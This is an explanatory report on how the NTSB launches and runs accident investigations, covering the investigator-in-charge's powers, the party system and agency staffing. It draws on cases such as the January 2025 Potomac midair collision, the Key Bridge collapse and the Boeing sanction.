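The investigator-in-charge first gets a briefing from the local authorities and the regional investigator, and asks whether anyone has found the recorders. Reporters may expect a statement immediately. The checklist then suggests that the investigator-in-charge, the Board member and the specialists who examine the aircraft go to the wreckage, while everyone else goes to the command post, usually in a hotel.

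At the wreckage, the investigator-in-charge judges how much work lies ahead, confirms that the site is secure and looks for hazards such as fuel, dangerous cargo, pressurised equipment, sharp metal and blood. Before the team goes in, the local incident commander, often from the police or fire service, has to identify hazardous materials and decide how to deal with them.

**Evidence that will decay** comes next. Under the NTSB's checklist, the investigator-in-charge orders its collection before the organisational meeting. The checklist's examples are paperwork and ice shapes. Ice on a wing can change how an aircraft flies and may melt within hours, and loose papers can blow away or get soaked.

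Some evidence disappears before any go team can collect it. The Department of Transportation allows two hours after an accident to test people for alcohol and four to test them for drugs. A team that needs two hours just to reach the airport can't meet the alcohol deadline, so employers at the scene have to do the testing.

**The organisational meeting** formally opens the investigation. Other work at the scene stops during the meeting, except search and recovery, which an NTSB representative stays to observe. The investigator-in-charge waits until the main parties have arrived, so if the team lands at night, the meeting may take place the next morning. For a large airline accident, the room should hold 100 to 150 people.

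The investigator-in-charge first asks reporters, lawyers and anyone else who can't contribute technically, such as an airline's accountant, to leave. Those who remain introduce themselves and hear the known facts and the rules. The investigator-in-charge then names the parties, consults the specialists who head the working groups, and assigns the parties' people to those groups. Under newer NTSB guidance, each party's coordinator must make sure all its group members sign a certification about the rules.

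**Working groups** start right after the meeting. While at the scene, members answer to the head of their group before their own employer. Each group keeps one official set of field notes, which every member must sign at the end. Members who disagree must attach their reasons in writing, and the NTSB treats silence as agreement. Nobody may leave until the investigator-in-charge has approved the notes.

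The airline, the manufacturer and the unions may later argue about the cause, but they have less room to dispute the facts if they have all signed the same measurements and photographs. The signatures don't show what the group failed to look for, though, and that could include a weakness that only one party's expert knows about.

### The daily routine

Under the manual and its checklist, the investigator-in-charge's day starts at about 7 a.m. with a meeting for NTSB staff only, where they can raise problems they would rather not mention in front of the parties. A meeting with the party coordinators follows, partly to catch disputes between companies early. The investigator-in-charge also visits the wreckage, preferably twice a day, and sets aside at least an hour to brief headquarters by phone. Another investigator, usually the structures specialist, runs the site between visits.

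Everyone meets again in the evening for a progress meeting. The checklist schedules the first meeting for 6 p.m., then moves the time to 5 p.m. after two days and 4 p.m. after that, because people get tired. The head of each group takes five to ten minutes to report what the group found, what it will do the next day and what help it needs.

The meeting deals only with facts, so nobody may ask what a finding implies or discuss the cause of the accident. This keeps a company's representatives from using the meeting to argue their case and makes it harder for the team to settle on an explanation before the evidence is in. Reporters, lawyers and the parties' press staff can't attend.

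**Press briefings** usually follow the progress meeting. The investigator-in-charge and the press officer go over the day's findings with the Board member, who should leave out anything unconfirmed or likely to make other evidence harder to collect, such as a disputed witness account. They also try to predict reporters' questions. The NTSB warned in 2002 that mentioning a pilot often prompts a question about pilot error, and that mentioning a drug test may lead reporters to ask whether the crew was under the influence.

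The investigator-in-charge attends press briefings but does not step in unless the Board member asks for help. The manual recommends a neutral expression because reporters may study the investigator's face for clues. It also supplies stock answers, such as "Right now we are not ruling anything out." Family specialists give relatives the same information at the same time, in a different place.

### Leaving the scene

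The on-scene phase typically lasts four to ten days, according to the NTSB's 2024 guidance, although some groups may stay for several weeks. After a few days, the groups have less to report, and the investigator-in-charge starts to release them. The work at the scene ends with a final progress meeting, held once little new information is coming in.

The NTSB can return the wreckage to its owner or keep some or all of it. According to the manual, it is often better to store the wreckage and keep control of it than to return it quickly, because a later finding may lead investigators to re-examine a part that nobody thought important. When the NTSB returns wreckage, a signed form lists every part it has kept.

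The investigator-in-charge also has to close the command post, return rented equipment and pay the hotel for the meeting rooms. The payment can't include coffee for participants, because the NTSB has no authority to buy it.

The groups then continue their fieldwork elsewhere. The powerplants group might watch a manufacturer take an engine apart, while the systems group visits an instrument maker and the operations group goes to the airline's training base. In Washington, the team agrees on deadlines and which issues to pursue. In 2002, investigators-in-charge had 20 days after their return to draft a memo on whether the Board should hold a public hearing.

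### The Washington collision of January 2025

The collision between an Army helicopter and a regional jet on 29 January 2025 put this routine under heavy strain, but the team barely had to travel. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River close to the NTSB's headquarters, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. In 2002, go teams left from that airport on the FAA's planes.

The first hours belonged to the rescuers. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report, gives the approximate times:

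- **8:48 p.m.** The aircraft collide, and the control tower alerts the airport's fire and rescue crews.
- **8:50 p.m.** The tower confirms that there is wreckage in the water near the end of runway 33 and closes that runway.
- **8:53 p.m.** The airport's rescue boats set out.
- **8:55 p.m.** The airport closes.
- **9:00 p.m.** The NTSB learns of the accident.

The airport's fire department later set up a command post on runway 33, with places for the FBI, the NTSB and the local police and fire services. Washington's fire department had already opened its own post across the river, which caused some confusion about who was in command and where boats should take the people they recovered. The shared post operated until about 6 a.m., when the work moved to a larger one on airport property.

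The go team responded on 30 January. NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy accompanied it, and Board member Todd Inman served as spokesperson. At a news conference that day, Homendy called the investigation an "all-hands-on-deck event". Inman listed groups for operations, structures, powerplants, systems, air traffic control, survival factors and the helicopter, according to the Associated Press' *The NTSB will investigate the Washington D.C. plane crash. Here's how* (2025). Human performance specialists would work within three of these groups.

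The final report lists 14 teams, more than Inman named. They include separate teams for the airplane's and the helicopter's operations, and others for medical evidence, materials, aircraft performance and safety data. Inman may have left some of these out of a short briefing, but the NTSB also doesn't treat its first list of groups as fixed. The safety data team dealt with records of earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes, and had little to do with the wreckage. The NTSB eventually named the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

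The investigation had 13 parties, including the Army, the FAA, the airline PSA and the air traffic controllers' union. Canada's Transportation Safety Board also took part because the jet was designed in Canada.

The wreckage lay in one to eight feet of water. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Navy's salvage office surveyed it with sonar and divers wearing helmet cameras. The Navy then raised it under the NTSB's supervision and took it to a secure hangar at the airport. FBI dive and evidence teams also helped. Together, the teams recovered more than 90% of the airplane.

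The structural evidence showed how the aircraft had collided. A section of the helicopter's tail rotor blade about two feet long was still stuck in the lower right side of the jet's rear fuselage. The jet's left wing had slash marks and traces of black paint. The NTSB's materials laboratory matched fibres from the wing and the left landing gear to the material of a Black Hawk's main rotor blades.

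Divers brought up both of the airplane's recorders intact, and the laboratory downloaded their data. Water had got into the helicopter's combined voice and data recorder, but investigators still recovered two hours of audio and more than 13 hours of flight data. That recorder did not store the time or the helicopter's position, so investigators used the moment of impact to align the data from the two aircraft. They found that moment in the helicopter's data, where rotor speed and acceleration changed abruptly, and matched it to the impact time on the airplane's recorder.

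**Testing the controllers** went less well, and a go team can't make up for delayed tests by arriving quickly. In its final report, the NTSB criticised the FAA's procedures for drug and alcohol tests after an accident. It recommended that an on-site supervisor decide whom to test, without waiting for an investigation or anyone's approval.

**The following weeks.** The NTSB typically publishes a preliminary report within a few weeks of an accident, summarizing the information from the scene without giving a cause. In urgent recommendations on the helicopter route, the agency asked the FAA to ban helicopters from a stretch of it whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from runway 15, and to designate an alternative. The final report dates these recommendations to 11 March 2025, but the agency has given the date as 7 March elsewhere.

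The final report followed in January 2026, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Inman summarised the failures in a separate statement, saying that a controller did not give the required alerts, the helicopter crew did not know or report its correct altitude, the FAA did not evaluate its own data, and the route design left no room for error. The Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be was part of the cause.

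The midair collision investigation took up an unusually large share of the agency's staff. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, said that the public file ran to more than 19,000 pages and that staff had kept working through a long government shutdown. In her written statement, she thanked nearly 90 employees by name, more than a fifth of the workforce, though many of them would also have worked on other cases during the year. Inman said staff had been told to work on an expedited timeline.

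### A smaller launch: Statesville, December 2025

The NTSB sends no go team to most accidents, including some fatal ones. InvestigateTV's *Fly By*, an analysis of NTSB records, found that over several years the agency left the work at the scene to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal crashes.

On 18 December 2025, a Cessna 550 business jet took off from Statesville Regional Airport in North Carolina and crashed at about 10:15 a.m. while returning to land. The go team left Washington Dulles Airport at about 5:30 p.m., a little over seven hours after the crash (NTSB, 2025). The two-hour standard of 2002 covers only the specialists' trip to the airport, and officials also have to decide to launch, choose a team and find an aircraft.

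The team had 16 people, including experts in systems, powerplants, recorders, drones and family assistance. Its investigator-in-charge, Dan Baker, had investigated aviation accidents for more than 25 years. Board member Michael Graham planned to hold the first press briefing the next day, and a press officer travelled with the team. The NTSB expected to stay at the scene for about a week.

Specialists in operations, air traffic control and meteorology worked from Washington to support the team. In 2002, the operations specialist had high priority for a seat on the FAA's plane, to deal with the airline's staff and the pilots' union at the scene. A business jet accident may involve neither an airline nor a pilots' union. The 2002 manual does not list drones among its specialties. The team included a recorder expert, so recorder work is no longer always left to staff in Washington, if it ever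 was.

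## What does the investigator-in-charge control?

A presidential appointee travelled with the Statesville team, but Dan Baker, a career investigator, was in charge. His authority came from 49 CFR Part 831, the investigation rules the NTSB rewrote in 2017. Under these rules, the investigator-in-charge (IIC) runs the field phase of a case "even when a Board Member is present".

The IIC also supervises everyone who takes part in the on-site investigation, including people from outside the NTSB, such as an airline's engineers. The IIC stays in charge until the agency adopts a report, and may still be running the case a year later.

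These provisions had the same wording in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2025. Congress amended several of the statutes behind them in May 2024, including those on subpoenas and the examination of evidence, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Parts of the 2017 rules may therefore not reflect those amendments.

### Evidence and witnesses

Any NTSB investigator, whether or not they lead the case, can enter property where an accident happened or its wreckage lies, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and take possession of wreckage and records. They can copy records and correspondence of any date, so they can trace a maintenance problem through years of emails. Under federal medical-privacy law, the NTSB is a public health authority, so a hospital can give it a pilot's records without the pilot's consent.

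Nobody may examine wreckage, records, mail or cargo without the IIC's authorization. The IIC can also order an autopsy if the investigation needs one.

By statute, only the NTSB decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it, and federal courts have upheld this control. The control matters because some tests can't be repeated. For example, taking a fuel pump apart may destroy the signs of how it failed, and if a manufacturer did this alone, no one else could check its findings.

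Witnesses may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, to an interview. The representative can advise the witness but can't add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. An investigator can remove a representative who breaks these rules, which makes it harder for an airline to use a pilot's interview to defend itself.

Most interviews are informal, but the NTSB can compel people to testify. Under the U.S. Code, the Board can authorize its members, its administrative law judges and any employee the Chairman designates to issue subpoenas. These can cover medical records and personal electronic devices, such as a truck driver's phone, and the NTSB can ask a federal district court to enforce them.

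Published rules differ on how much subpoena power the IIC holds. Under the NTSB's 2002 manual, investigators who might lead a case were to keep blank subpoena forms, but they needed approval to issue one. The division chief had to agree that the subpoena was necessary, and the director of the aviation office then had to get written authority from the Chairman. The authorized official, often the IIC, could sign and serve it only after that.

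Under the NTSB's 2017 rule for marine cases, IICs may sign and issue subpoenas, administer oaths and take depositions. The rule doesn't describe any such chain of approval. The general rules refer to subpoena authority "delegated to investigative officers". The IIC may therefore sign the subpoena, but that power comes from the Chairman.

The manual reserved sworn testimony during fieldwork for difficult cases, such as when sources contradicted each other, a witness wouldn't cooperate, or the information was both critical and highly controversial.

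### Parties and what they may say

The IIC decides which organisations to admit as parties. Only the FAA has a right to take part. Others qualify if their employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and they can supply technical staff to help. Where practical, they should not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident, and they can't send a lawyer or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. The NTSB's manual also allows the IIC to admit a party but give it only certain facts.

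A party that disobeys instructions or withholds information can lose its place in the investigation. Parties may still conduct internal reviews, but the party agreement requires them to tell the IIC what those reviews cover and to share the findings. If a party plans a safety improvement because of something it learned from the NTSB's investigation, it must tell the IIC first. An airline can therefore act on a suspect part without waiting for the final report, and the IIC learns of the change before evidence elsewhere in the fleet disappears.

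The IIC also controls what information parties can release. A party can share information internally with people who need it to fix a safety problem. Any other release, even a bulletin to its own employees, needs the IIC's approval. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, updated in March 2025, this gives the investigation one official voice. The rule stops a manufacturer from blaming the pilots on television in the first week, but also prevents the pilots' union from answering rumours about them.

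### Decisions that belong to other people

The table shows who makes the other main decisions in a large aviation case, according to the manual and the 2017 rules.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to send a go team | The director of the aviation office, after consulting the Chairman or senior managers |
| Whether a Board member travels | The Board member on call |
| What a working group's factual report contains | The head of the group, with approval from the IIC and a supervisor |
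| When to return wreckage | The IIC and the group heads, in consultation with the office director |
| Which deadlines apply if specialists disagree about them | The office directors |
| Whether to hold a public hearing | The Board, which votes on a memo that the IIC drafts and the office director signs |
| Whether to publish information that a company considers confidential | The NTSB, after its lawyers negotiate with the company's and with at least 10 days' notice |
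| Probable cause | The Board, or the office director under delegated authority |

The Board member who speaks for the team at the scene may later vote on the report. If that member had also chosen the witnesses and ordered the tests, they would be judging their own work.

If the Board holds a public hearing, a Board member presides and approves the major decisions about which issues to cover and which witnesses to call. The IIC usually serves as the hearing officer, who organizes the hearing and heads the panel of NTSB specialists that questions witnesses. The IIC's extra powers as hearing officer apply only to that hearing.

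The manual also sets out how to settle disputes at the scene. Someone with a complaint takes it first to the head of their working group. If the two can't resolve it, the IIC discusses it with the coordinator for that person's employer. After that, it goes to the chief of the major investigations division and then to the office director. An airline that disagrees with an IIC's decision can therefore appeal it without going to the Board member at the scene.

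The IIC shares control of the final report with many more people. Each group head writes a factual report and a separate analysis. Group members can comment on a draft of the factual report, but they never see the analysis, which stays inside the NTSB. A report writer turns this material into a draft of the final report, and the team meets to agree on the main issues and the general direction of the probable cause. The draft then goes to the group heads, to the office directors, and finally to the Board members, who should have it at least two weeks before they meet.

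At the Board meeting, the IIC summarizes the investigation and should expect to answer every question, so the staff rehearse at least twice. The Board members then discuss and vote on the findings, recommendations and probable cause. They can change the report or send it back for more work, and a member who disagrees can add a written dissent. The IIC has no vote, and under the manual, staff should present their conclusions as proposals until the Board has voted.

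Members also have sources other than the IIC. The manual gives them access to the group heads' analyses and the parties' written submissions, which can propose a different probable cause. A memo with the draft report must describe any unresolved staff disagreements. A team member who thinks the IIC is wrong can therefore get that view to the members, at least in cases that reach the Board.

### What the IIC can't require of other agencies

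The IIC has less control over other government investigators. In 2014, the NTSB proposed requiring employees of other federal agencies to contact the IIC before questioning witnesses or gathering evidence for their own inquiries. The Department of Transportation objected that the NTSB's priority did not give it "advance approval" over other agencies' investigations. The department also warned that the rule could delay urgent safety orders, because its inspectors might reach the scene first.

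The NTSB dropped the requirement. The final rule gives it first access to wreckage and witnesses, and expects other agencies to coordinate with the IIC so that they don't interfere or duplicate work. It also confirms that those agencies can run their own investigations and get information directly from the parties. The FAA can therefore pursue a case against an airline while it helps the NTSB investigate the same accident.

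The risk of FAA punishment can make witnesses less willing to talk. In 2002, the NTSB told its staff that FAA representatives must not use their place in an investigation to build a case for punishment. But United Airlines complained in its comments on the 2014 proposal that information the FAA obtained for safety purposes frequently ended up in disciplinary actions against employees or the company. It asked that the FAA warn the IIC and the company before using information this way. The 2017 rules don't require such a warning, and they explicitly allow the FAA to collect data for enforcement. An IIC can therefore tell a mechanic that the NTSB doesn't assign blame, but can't promise that the FAA won't act on what the mechanic has done.

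### Investigators who work alone

Most IICs never lead a team like Baker's. The NTSB's regional offices in Anchorage, Seattle, Denver and Washington handle many of the agency's aviation cases. In the simplest of these, one investigator does the work that a Board member, a press officer and several group heads would share in a major investigation. On a launch with only a few specialists, the IIC may also cover several technical subjects.

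An IIC who works alone has the same legal powers. They can seize an engine, decide how to test it, and name the aircraft's manufacturer as a party. If they travel to the scene, they may brief local reporters. Otherwise, the press office in Washington releases the information.

If the IIC stays in the office, they can designate an FAA employee to do the fieldwork with the same authority as an NTSB investigator. The case remains the NTSB's, and the rules bar anyone from treating it as a joint investigation.

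The investigator-in-charge has more influence over the result in a small case, because there may be no group heads to write competing analyses and the Board usually doesn't vote. Supervisors still review the work, but they usually have only the evidence the investigator collected.

Anyone with a direct interest in the case can ask the NTSB to reconsider its findings if they have new facts or can show that the analysis was wrong. Under the manual, someone who didn't work on the original investigation should draft the answer if staffing permits. The process is a useful safeguard for a manufacturer with engineers and lawyers, but it helps a private pilot's family much less.

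### When investigators suspect a crime

The IIC doesn't decide whether an accident becomes a criminal case. Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, a federal law enforcement agency that suspects an intentional crime notifies the Board, which must then work with the agency to preserve the evidence. The Attorney General then decides whether the FBI takes priority.

If the evidence points to a crime, under the manual the NTSB continues its investigation as far as necessary to determine the probable cause and address any safety problems, and helps the criminal investigators if they ask. Police and FBI agents don't become parties, so they aren't subject to the IIC's instructions the way an airline is. The IIC explains to them how the NTSB works and which evidence it needs them to protect, and refers any dispute to the NTSB's lawyers.

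The handover requires intent, so a careless repair would not trigger it, even if a prosecutor could charge someone for the repair. The NTSB can therefore keep leading its investigation while a criminal inquiry runs alongside it.

The FBI often goes to accident sites even when nobody suspects a crime. Its agents help the go team photograph and map the wreckage and collect evidence. The NTSB warns reporters not to assume that the FBI's presence means a criminal investigation is under way.

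### The Key Bridge collapse

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power and hit a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew working on it. The NTSB, the Coast Guard and the FBI all went to the scene. The NTSB led the safety investigation, with Marcel Muise as its investigator-in-charge.

Muise's relationship with the Coast Guard was closer to a partnership than Baker's with the FAA at Statesville. In marine cases, the NTSB and the Coast Guard choose which of them will lead at the scene, but they collect evidence as equal partners. The Coast Guard had objected to the NTSB's 2014 proposal because it thought the description of the IIC's role could put Coast Guard personnel under the IIC's direction. The NTSB kept the description but added duties to coordinate with the Coast Guard and make sure other federal agencies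 got the information they needed.

The agencies also had different jobs. The NTSB was looking for a probable cause and ways to prevent another accident. The Coast Guard reports on causes too, but it also examines mariners' licences and identifies possible crimes. The NTSB also has to evaluate the Coast Guard's own regulations and practices, so it can't leave the analysis to the Coast Guard.

Because the NTSB led, its rules on parties, testing and public statements applied to the whole safety investigation. If the Coast Guard had led, the NTSB's rules would have covered only work the NTSB directed at the Coast Guard's request and any extra evidence the NTSB chose to collect, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

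Muise did not control the harbour. The first priorities were to find the missing workers and then to clear the wreckage to reopen the port to ships, and the Coast Guard played a leading part in both. Under the 2017 marine rule, the NTSB sends its requests to preserve evidence in such an emergency through the Coast Guard's investigating officer and avoids interfering with the response. An IIC in this position has to persuade the people moving the steel to protect the pieces the investigation needs.

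Homendy was the NTSB's spokesperson in Baltimore. Muise also spoke at a briefing the day after the collapse and read out a timeline from the ship's voyage data recorder. The rules allow an IIC to release facts at the scene alongside the Board member. This also meant that the recorder evidence was presented by the person who best understood its limits.

In April, FBI agents boarded the ship with court authorization. The NTSB continued its own investigation during the criminal inquiry and kept control of it. At the end of 2024, the NTSB still listed the case as open and was working with others to better protect bridge piers. In November 2025, the Board found that a loose signal wire had led to the loss of power.

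Which agency has priority is less clear for ships than for aircraft. In its 2017 marine rule, the NTSB claims priority over every federal agency except the Coast Guard, but the statute's priority clause doesn't cover marine cases. If the FBI had suspected a deliberate collision, the agencies might have had to negotiate whose investigation took priority.

### Is one leader a good idea?

A single career leader can make decisions faster than a committee of parties with opposing interests. This matters when, for example, the tide is rising over wreckage and someone has to choose what to lift first. The NTSB dropped a plan to write formal stages of investigation into its 2017 rules partly because investigators at an accident site often have to make decisions immediately.

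Continuity matters more as the case goes on, because whoever leads the investigation at the end, often more than a year after the accident, needs to know why the team ruled out a theory in the first week. A career investigator is better suited to this than a Board member, since members serve five-year terms and only sometimes have an investigative background.

The IIC's neutrality also helps keep the parties working together. An engine maker and an airline may suspect each other, but both can take instructions from someone who works for neither. Congress gave the NTSB priority over other federal agencies in 1981 for a similar reason. A House committee wrote that a lead agency would prevent duplicate investigations and disputes over jurisdiction.

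The most obvious risk is that the IIC will be overloaded. The manual makes the IIC responsible for the evidence, the parties, vendor contracts, daily reports to headquarters, database entries and the public docket. On large accidents, the NTSB sends a second IIC to run the site, and an assistant may help with family briefings. A colleague in Washington handles the first paperwork.

An overloaded IIC can delay other people's work too. The National Business Aviation Association warned in its comments on the 2014 proposal that requiring other agencies to coordinate with a "resource constrained" IIC could slow investigations. California's rail transit regulator told the NTSB that delays in getting evidence had already limited its ability to act on safety concerns. Neither comment measures how often this happens, but the California complaint deserves more weight because it describes actual experience.

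A single leader can also settle on the wrong explanation early. In a large investigation, the facts-only progress meetings and separate working groups reduce this risk, and parties can submit a competing theory directly to the Board. These safeguards depend on several specialists and a Board vote, so they offer much less protection in the small cases that make up most of the NTSB's work.

The IIC's powers belong to whoever the NTSB designates, so the agency can appoint a replacement immediately if the IIC resigns or falls ill. The replacement would inherit signed field notes, status reports and a list of unfinished work, but wouldn't have seen the wreckage in place or heard the first interviews, and notes can't fully make up for that. The 2017 rules don't require a deputy, although a second IIC who has been at the scene from the first day would be the obvious successor.

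## How does so small an agency staff its investigations?

The NTSB had 386 employees in 2006 and 416 in September 2025. Over the same period its annual budget rose from $76.7 million to $145 million, but consumer prices rose by about 60%, so the real increase was less than a fifth. When GAO audited the agency in 2023, it had about 400 staff, roughly as many as 20 years earlier, although the transport industry had grown and its technology had changed a great deal.

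The NTSB's staff did grow for a while. According to InvestigateTV, the agency hired 57 people in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022, and reached a high of 445 employees the following year. It then lost 29. The administration exempted public safety jobs from its 2025 hiring freeze, and Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that the NTSB had kept its probationary employees despite the wider cuts. Even so, the NTSB told Congress in April 2026 that the freeze, retirements and other departures had reduced its workforce, and that it expected to lose more people.

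Retirement is the larger long-term problem. Homendy wrote in the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* that about 25% of employees could retire within a year and about 40% within five. Employees tend to stay for a long time, and replacements with the right technical skills and work experience are hard to find. She warned that the workforce could fall well below 400, although Congress has directed the NTSB to have 445.

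Homendy's target is 485 to 500 staff, according to *Flying*, but the administration has asked for fewer. Its request for fiscal 2025 would have paid for 455 people, and the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025) cut that to 445. The 2027 request stays at 445, with $145 million for operations, $6 million less than Congress has authorised. It also includes a one-time payment of $42 million to move the agency's headquarters. The NTSB told Congress that without this payment it would have to cut safety staff significantly.

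### Staff by mode

GAO counted the staff in each investigative office in fiscal 2022. The NTSB's budget uses full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work for a year), so the first column below is not exactly comparable with the others.

| Office | Staff, 2022 (GAO) | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Full-time equivalents, 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 119 | 118 | 132 |
| Highway | 30 | 33 | 36 |
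| Marine | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Railroad, pipeline and hazardous materials | 32 | 45 | 49 |
| Research and engineering | Not counted | 45 | 48 |

These figures include managers, report writers and administrators, so the number of investigators is smaller. GAO put it at 203 for the four transport offices in 2006. In 2024, InvestigateTV reported that fewer than 100 investigators were handling more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

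Caseloads vary widely between the NTSB's offices. The agency conducted more than 8,300 investigations from fiscal 2017 to 2021, and GAO found that 96% of them were in aviation. That is roughly 13 cases a year for each person in the aviation office and fewer than one for each person in the other three. Most aviation cases are small, and an investigator can have several open at once. A highway or railroad case usually involves a team, travel and a long report, so the other offices can be busy with far fewer cases.

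The research and engineering office serves every mode of transport. Its staff read recorders, test materials, reconstruct accidents and assess medical evidence. The office for each mode therefore doesn't have to hire its own metallurgist, but investigators of a train collision and an airliner crash in the same month may need the same laboratory staff.

Pay and benefits take up about 74% of the NTSB's budget. Travel cost $3.3 million in fiscal 2025, about 2% of spending. Investigating a small accident from the office probably saves more in investigators' time than in fares and hotels.

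### How the parties fill the gap

A large airline accident investigation may involve 100 or more specialists, equal to about a quarter of the NTSB's workforce. Most of them come from the parties, which continue to employ them and supply their protective equipment.

The Coast Guard has the same legal right to take part in marine cases that the FAA has in aviation. The NTSB decides whether to grant party status to anyone else.

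The NTSB turns away lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives. It also turns away outside consultants except in extremely rare cases, because it admits a company for what the company's own employees know about its product. This favours organisations with engineers on staff. Victims' families get regular briefings but have no practical way to put their own expert into a working group.

Nearly everyone a party sends must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The signer accepts these conditions:

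- They will follow the NTSB's instructions and won't withhold any relevant information from it.
- They are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit.
- Once the investigator-in-charge lifts the limits on sharing information, neither they nor their organisation will claim in a civil suit over the accident that what they received through the investigation is privileged.

If a manufacturer learns damaging facts during an investigation, the last condition of the certification forbids it to use its place in the investigation to keep them from the victims' lawyers. The facts may eventually appear in court, even though the law keeps the NTSB's own report out of a suit for damages.

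Federal regulators, law enforcement agencies and foreign governments' representatives don't sign the form. An airline's engineer must promise not to use the investigation to prepare a lawsuit, but the FAA inspector in the same group makes no such promise. United Airlines, in its comments on the NTSB's rules, raised the worry that information given for safety purposes may end up in an enforcement case, and this difference adds to that worry.

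The NTSB gives each party's coordinator the field notes of every working group, including groups in which the party has no members. But the NTSB specialist who heads a group can finish its factual report without the members' agreement. Limits on sharing facts within a party's own organisation normally end with the fact-finding phase. Parties may not comment publicly on possible findings, including the probable cause, until the Board adopts the final report.

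Keeping the parties out of the analysis makes sense because an airline and an engine maker can both check a measurement, even if they expect to face each other in court. They are much less likely to agree on whether a worn part or a missed inspection mattered more, and the answer could affect how much each pays.

Facts and analysis are harder to keep apart in practice than in principle. The parties' experts help decide which components to test, and that choice affects what evidence the analysts have. The NTSB invites these experts because they often know the most about the components.

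### Do companies investigate themselves?

*Safety in the Skies*, a 2000 study by the policy research organisation RAND, found that the party system worked well enough in most cases, but that tension between the NTSB and the FAA, or the prospect of lawsuits, could compromise it. In a passage that InvestigateTV quoted, RAND called this an inherent conflict of interest that "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize, the integrity of the NTSB investigation".

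The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations, so it matters whether people trust its reports. If passengers or foreign regulators think a manufacturer shaped a report, they may discount it even if its findings are correct.

The NTSB's main defence of the party system is that the agency stays in charge. Joe Sedor, the chief technical adviser in its aviation office, told InvestigateTV in 2024, "We do not delegate the investigation." He said the agency often needs outside help because its cases outnumber its staff by ten to one. The NTSB's guidance for parties also argues that the system is the most effective way to investigate a major accident, and that it lets a company start correcting a fault before the final report comes out.

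The defence is strongest in large investigations, where NTSB specialists head the working groups and companies with opposing interests watch each other. Boeing was a party to the Alaska Airlines investigation, and the Board still found that Boeing's failures were the probable cause of the accident.

Small cases have fewer of these protections, and in those cases critics worry more about the FAA than about the companies. InvestigateTV found that from 2015 to 2023, the NTSB initially marked an average of 14.1% of its aviation cases each year for a visit to the scene. On average, its staff did not travel to at least 21.8% of fatal accidents. The pandemic raised the average for fatal accidents, because the figure was 77.3% in 2020. If the reporters weighted each year equally, the average for the other eight years was about 15%, or roughly one fatal accident in seven.

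An FAA inspector does the work at many of these scenes. John Goglia, a former Board member, told InvestigateTV that the NTSB risks missing critical details this way, and he objected to treating the FAA's work as equivalent. FAA staff who stand in for the NTSB must be at least aviation safety inspectors, must have taken a basic course in accident investigation, and must take further courses "as soon as practicable". An NTSB job advertisement asked for experience on multiple complex investigations.

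One of these accidents killed Steve Barnes, a well-known lawyer, and his niece Elizabeth in October 2020, when his single-engine plane went into a spiral dive near Buffalo, New York. The NTSB sent nobody, citing the pandemic, even though two members of Congress asked it to send investigators. Federal guidance at the time allowed travel for safety investigations, and NTSB investigators went to a fatal crash in Alabama five days later.

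NTSB staff examined the recovered wreckage about six weeks after the accident. They found no mechanical failure that would explain it and concluded that Barnes had lost control "for undetermined reasons". Sedor said the agency had lost no information by staying away. Barnes's partner, Ellen Sturm, thinks investigators could have missed something by not recovering the wreckage themselves. Neither can prove their view now. An investigator at the scene might have found nothing more, but it is difficult to be confident that no information was lost when the accident remains unexplained.

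### The Boeing sanction

As a party to the Alaska Airlines investigation, Boeing signed an agreement that forbids disclosing nonpublic information from the investigation or analyzing facts the NTSB has already released. In June 2024, a Boeing executive did both while briefing reporters at the company's factory in Renton, Washington.

Two days later, the NTSB announced sanctions. Boeing remained a party, but the NTSB cut off its access to the information investigators were producing and said it would subpoena any records it needed from Boeing. Boeing also lost the right to question other participants at the NTSB's hearing that August.

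The NTSB could have removed Boeing from the investigation, but Boeing had built the aircraft and held many of the records, so expelling it might have hurt the investigators more than the company. The agency didn't give this as its reason. Under the sanction, Boeing lost most of the benefits of being a party but still had to supply information. The NTSB can't fine a party for talking to the press, so the main pressure it can apply is withholding information, backed by subpoenas.

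The case shows that the NTSB will discipline even a very large manufacturer. It is weaker evidence that the agency can police the conflict that worried RAND, because a press briefing is easy to notice. It would be much harder to detect a company engineer who steered a working group away from an awkward test or failed to mention a relevant document. The certification forbids withholding information, but the NTSB can enforce that rule only if it discovers the violation.

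### What a surge costs

The parties supply extra people for new accidents, but they can't finish the NTSB's other reports because they have no part in the analysis. The agency's own specialists have to finish those, and many of them are also on call, so their open cases wait when they launch.

Accidents also come in clusters. In 17 days in early 2025, the NTSB took on four accidents in three modes of transport:

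- **29 January:** the midair collision in Washington
- **6 February:** the crash of a Cessna 208B near Nome, Alaska
- **9 February:** a collision between two light-rail trains in Somerville, Massachusetts
- **14 February:** a multivehicle crash on Interstate 80 near Green River, Wyoming

In April, while the Washington investigation was still under way, a helicopter broke up over the Hudson River, and two days later a small plane crashed near Copake, New York.

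Foreign accidents add to the NTSB's workload. Under international agreements, the United States helps investigate accidents abroad if, for example, the aircraft was designed or built in America. The NTSB expects about 450 new foreign cases a year. Most take little time, but the crash of a Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad, India, cost it $302,871 in fiscal 2025, and the crash of a Boeing 737 in Muan, South Korea, cost $298,739. These sums cover staff pay, travel and other direct costs. Foreign cases cost $1.6 million in total that year, up from $1.2 million the year before, though the NTSB spent more in 2013 and 2019.

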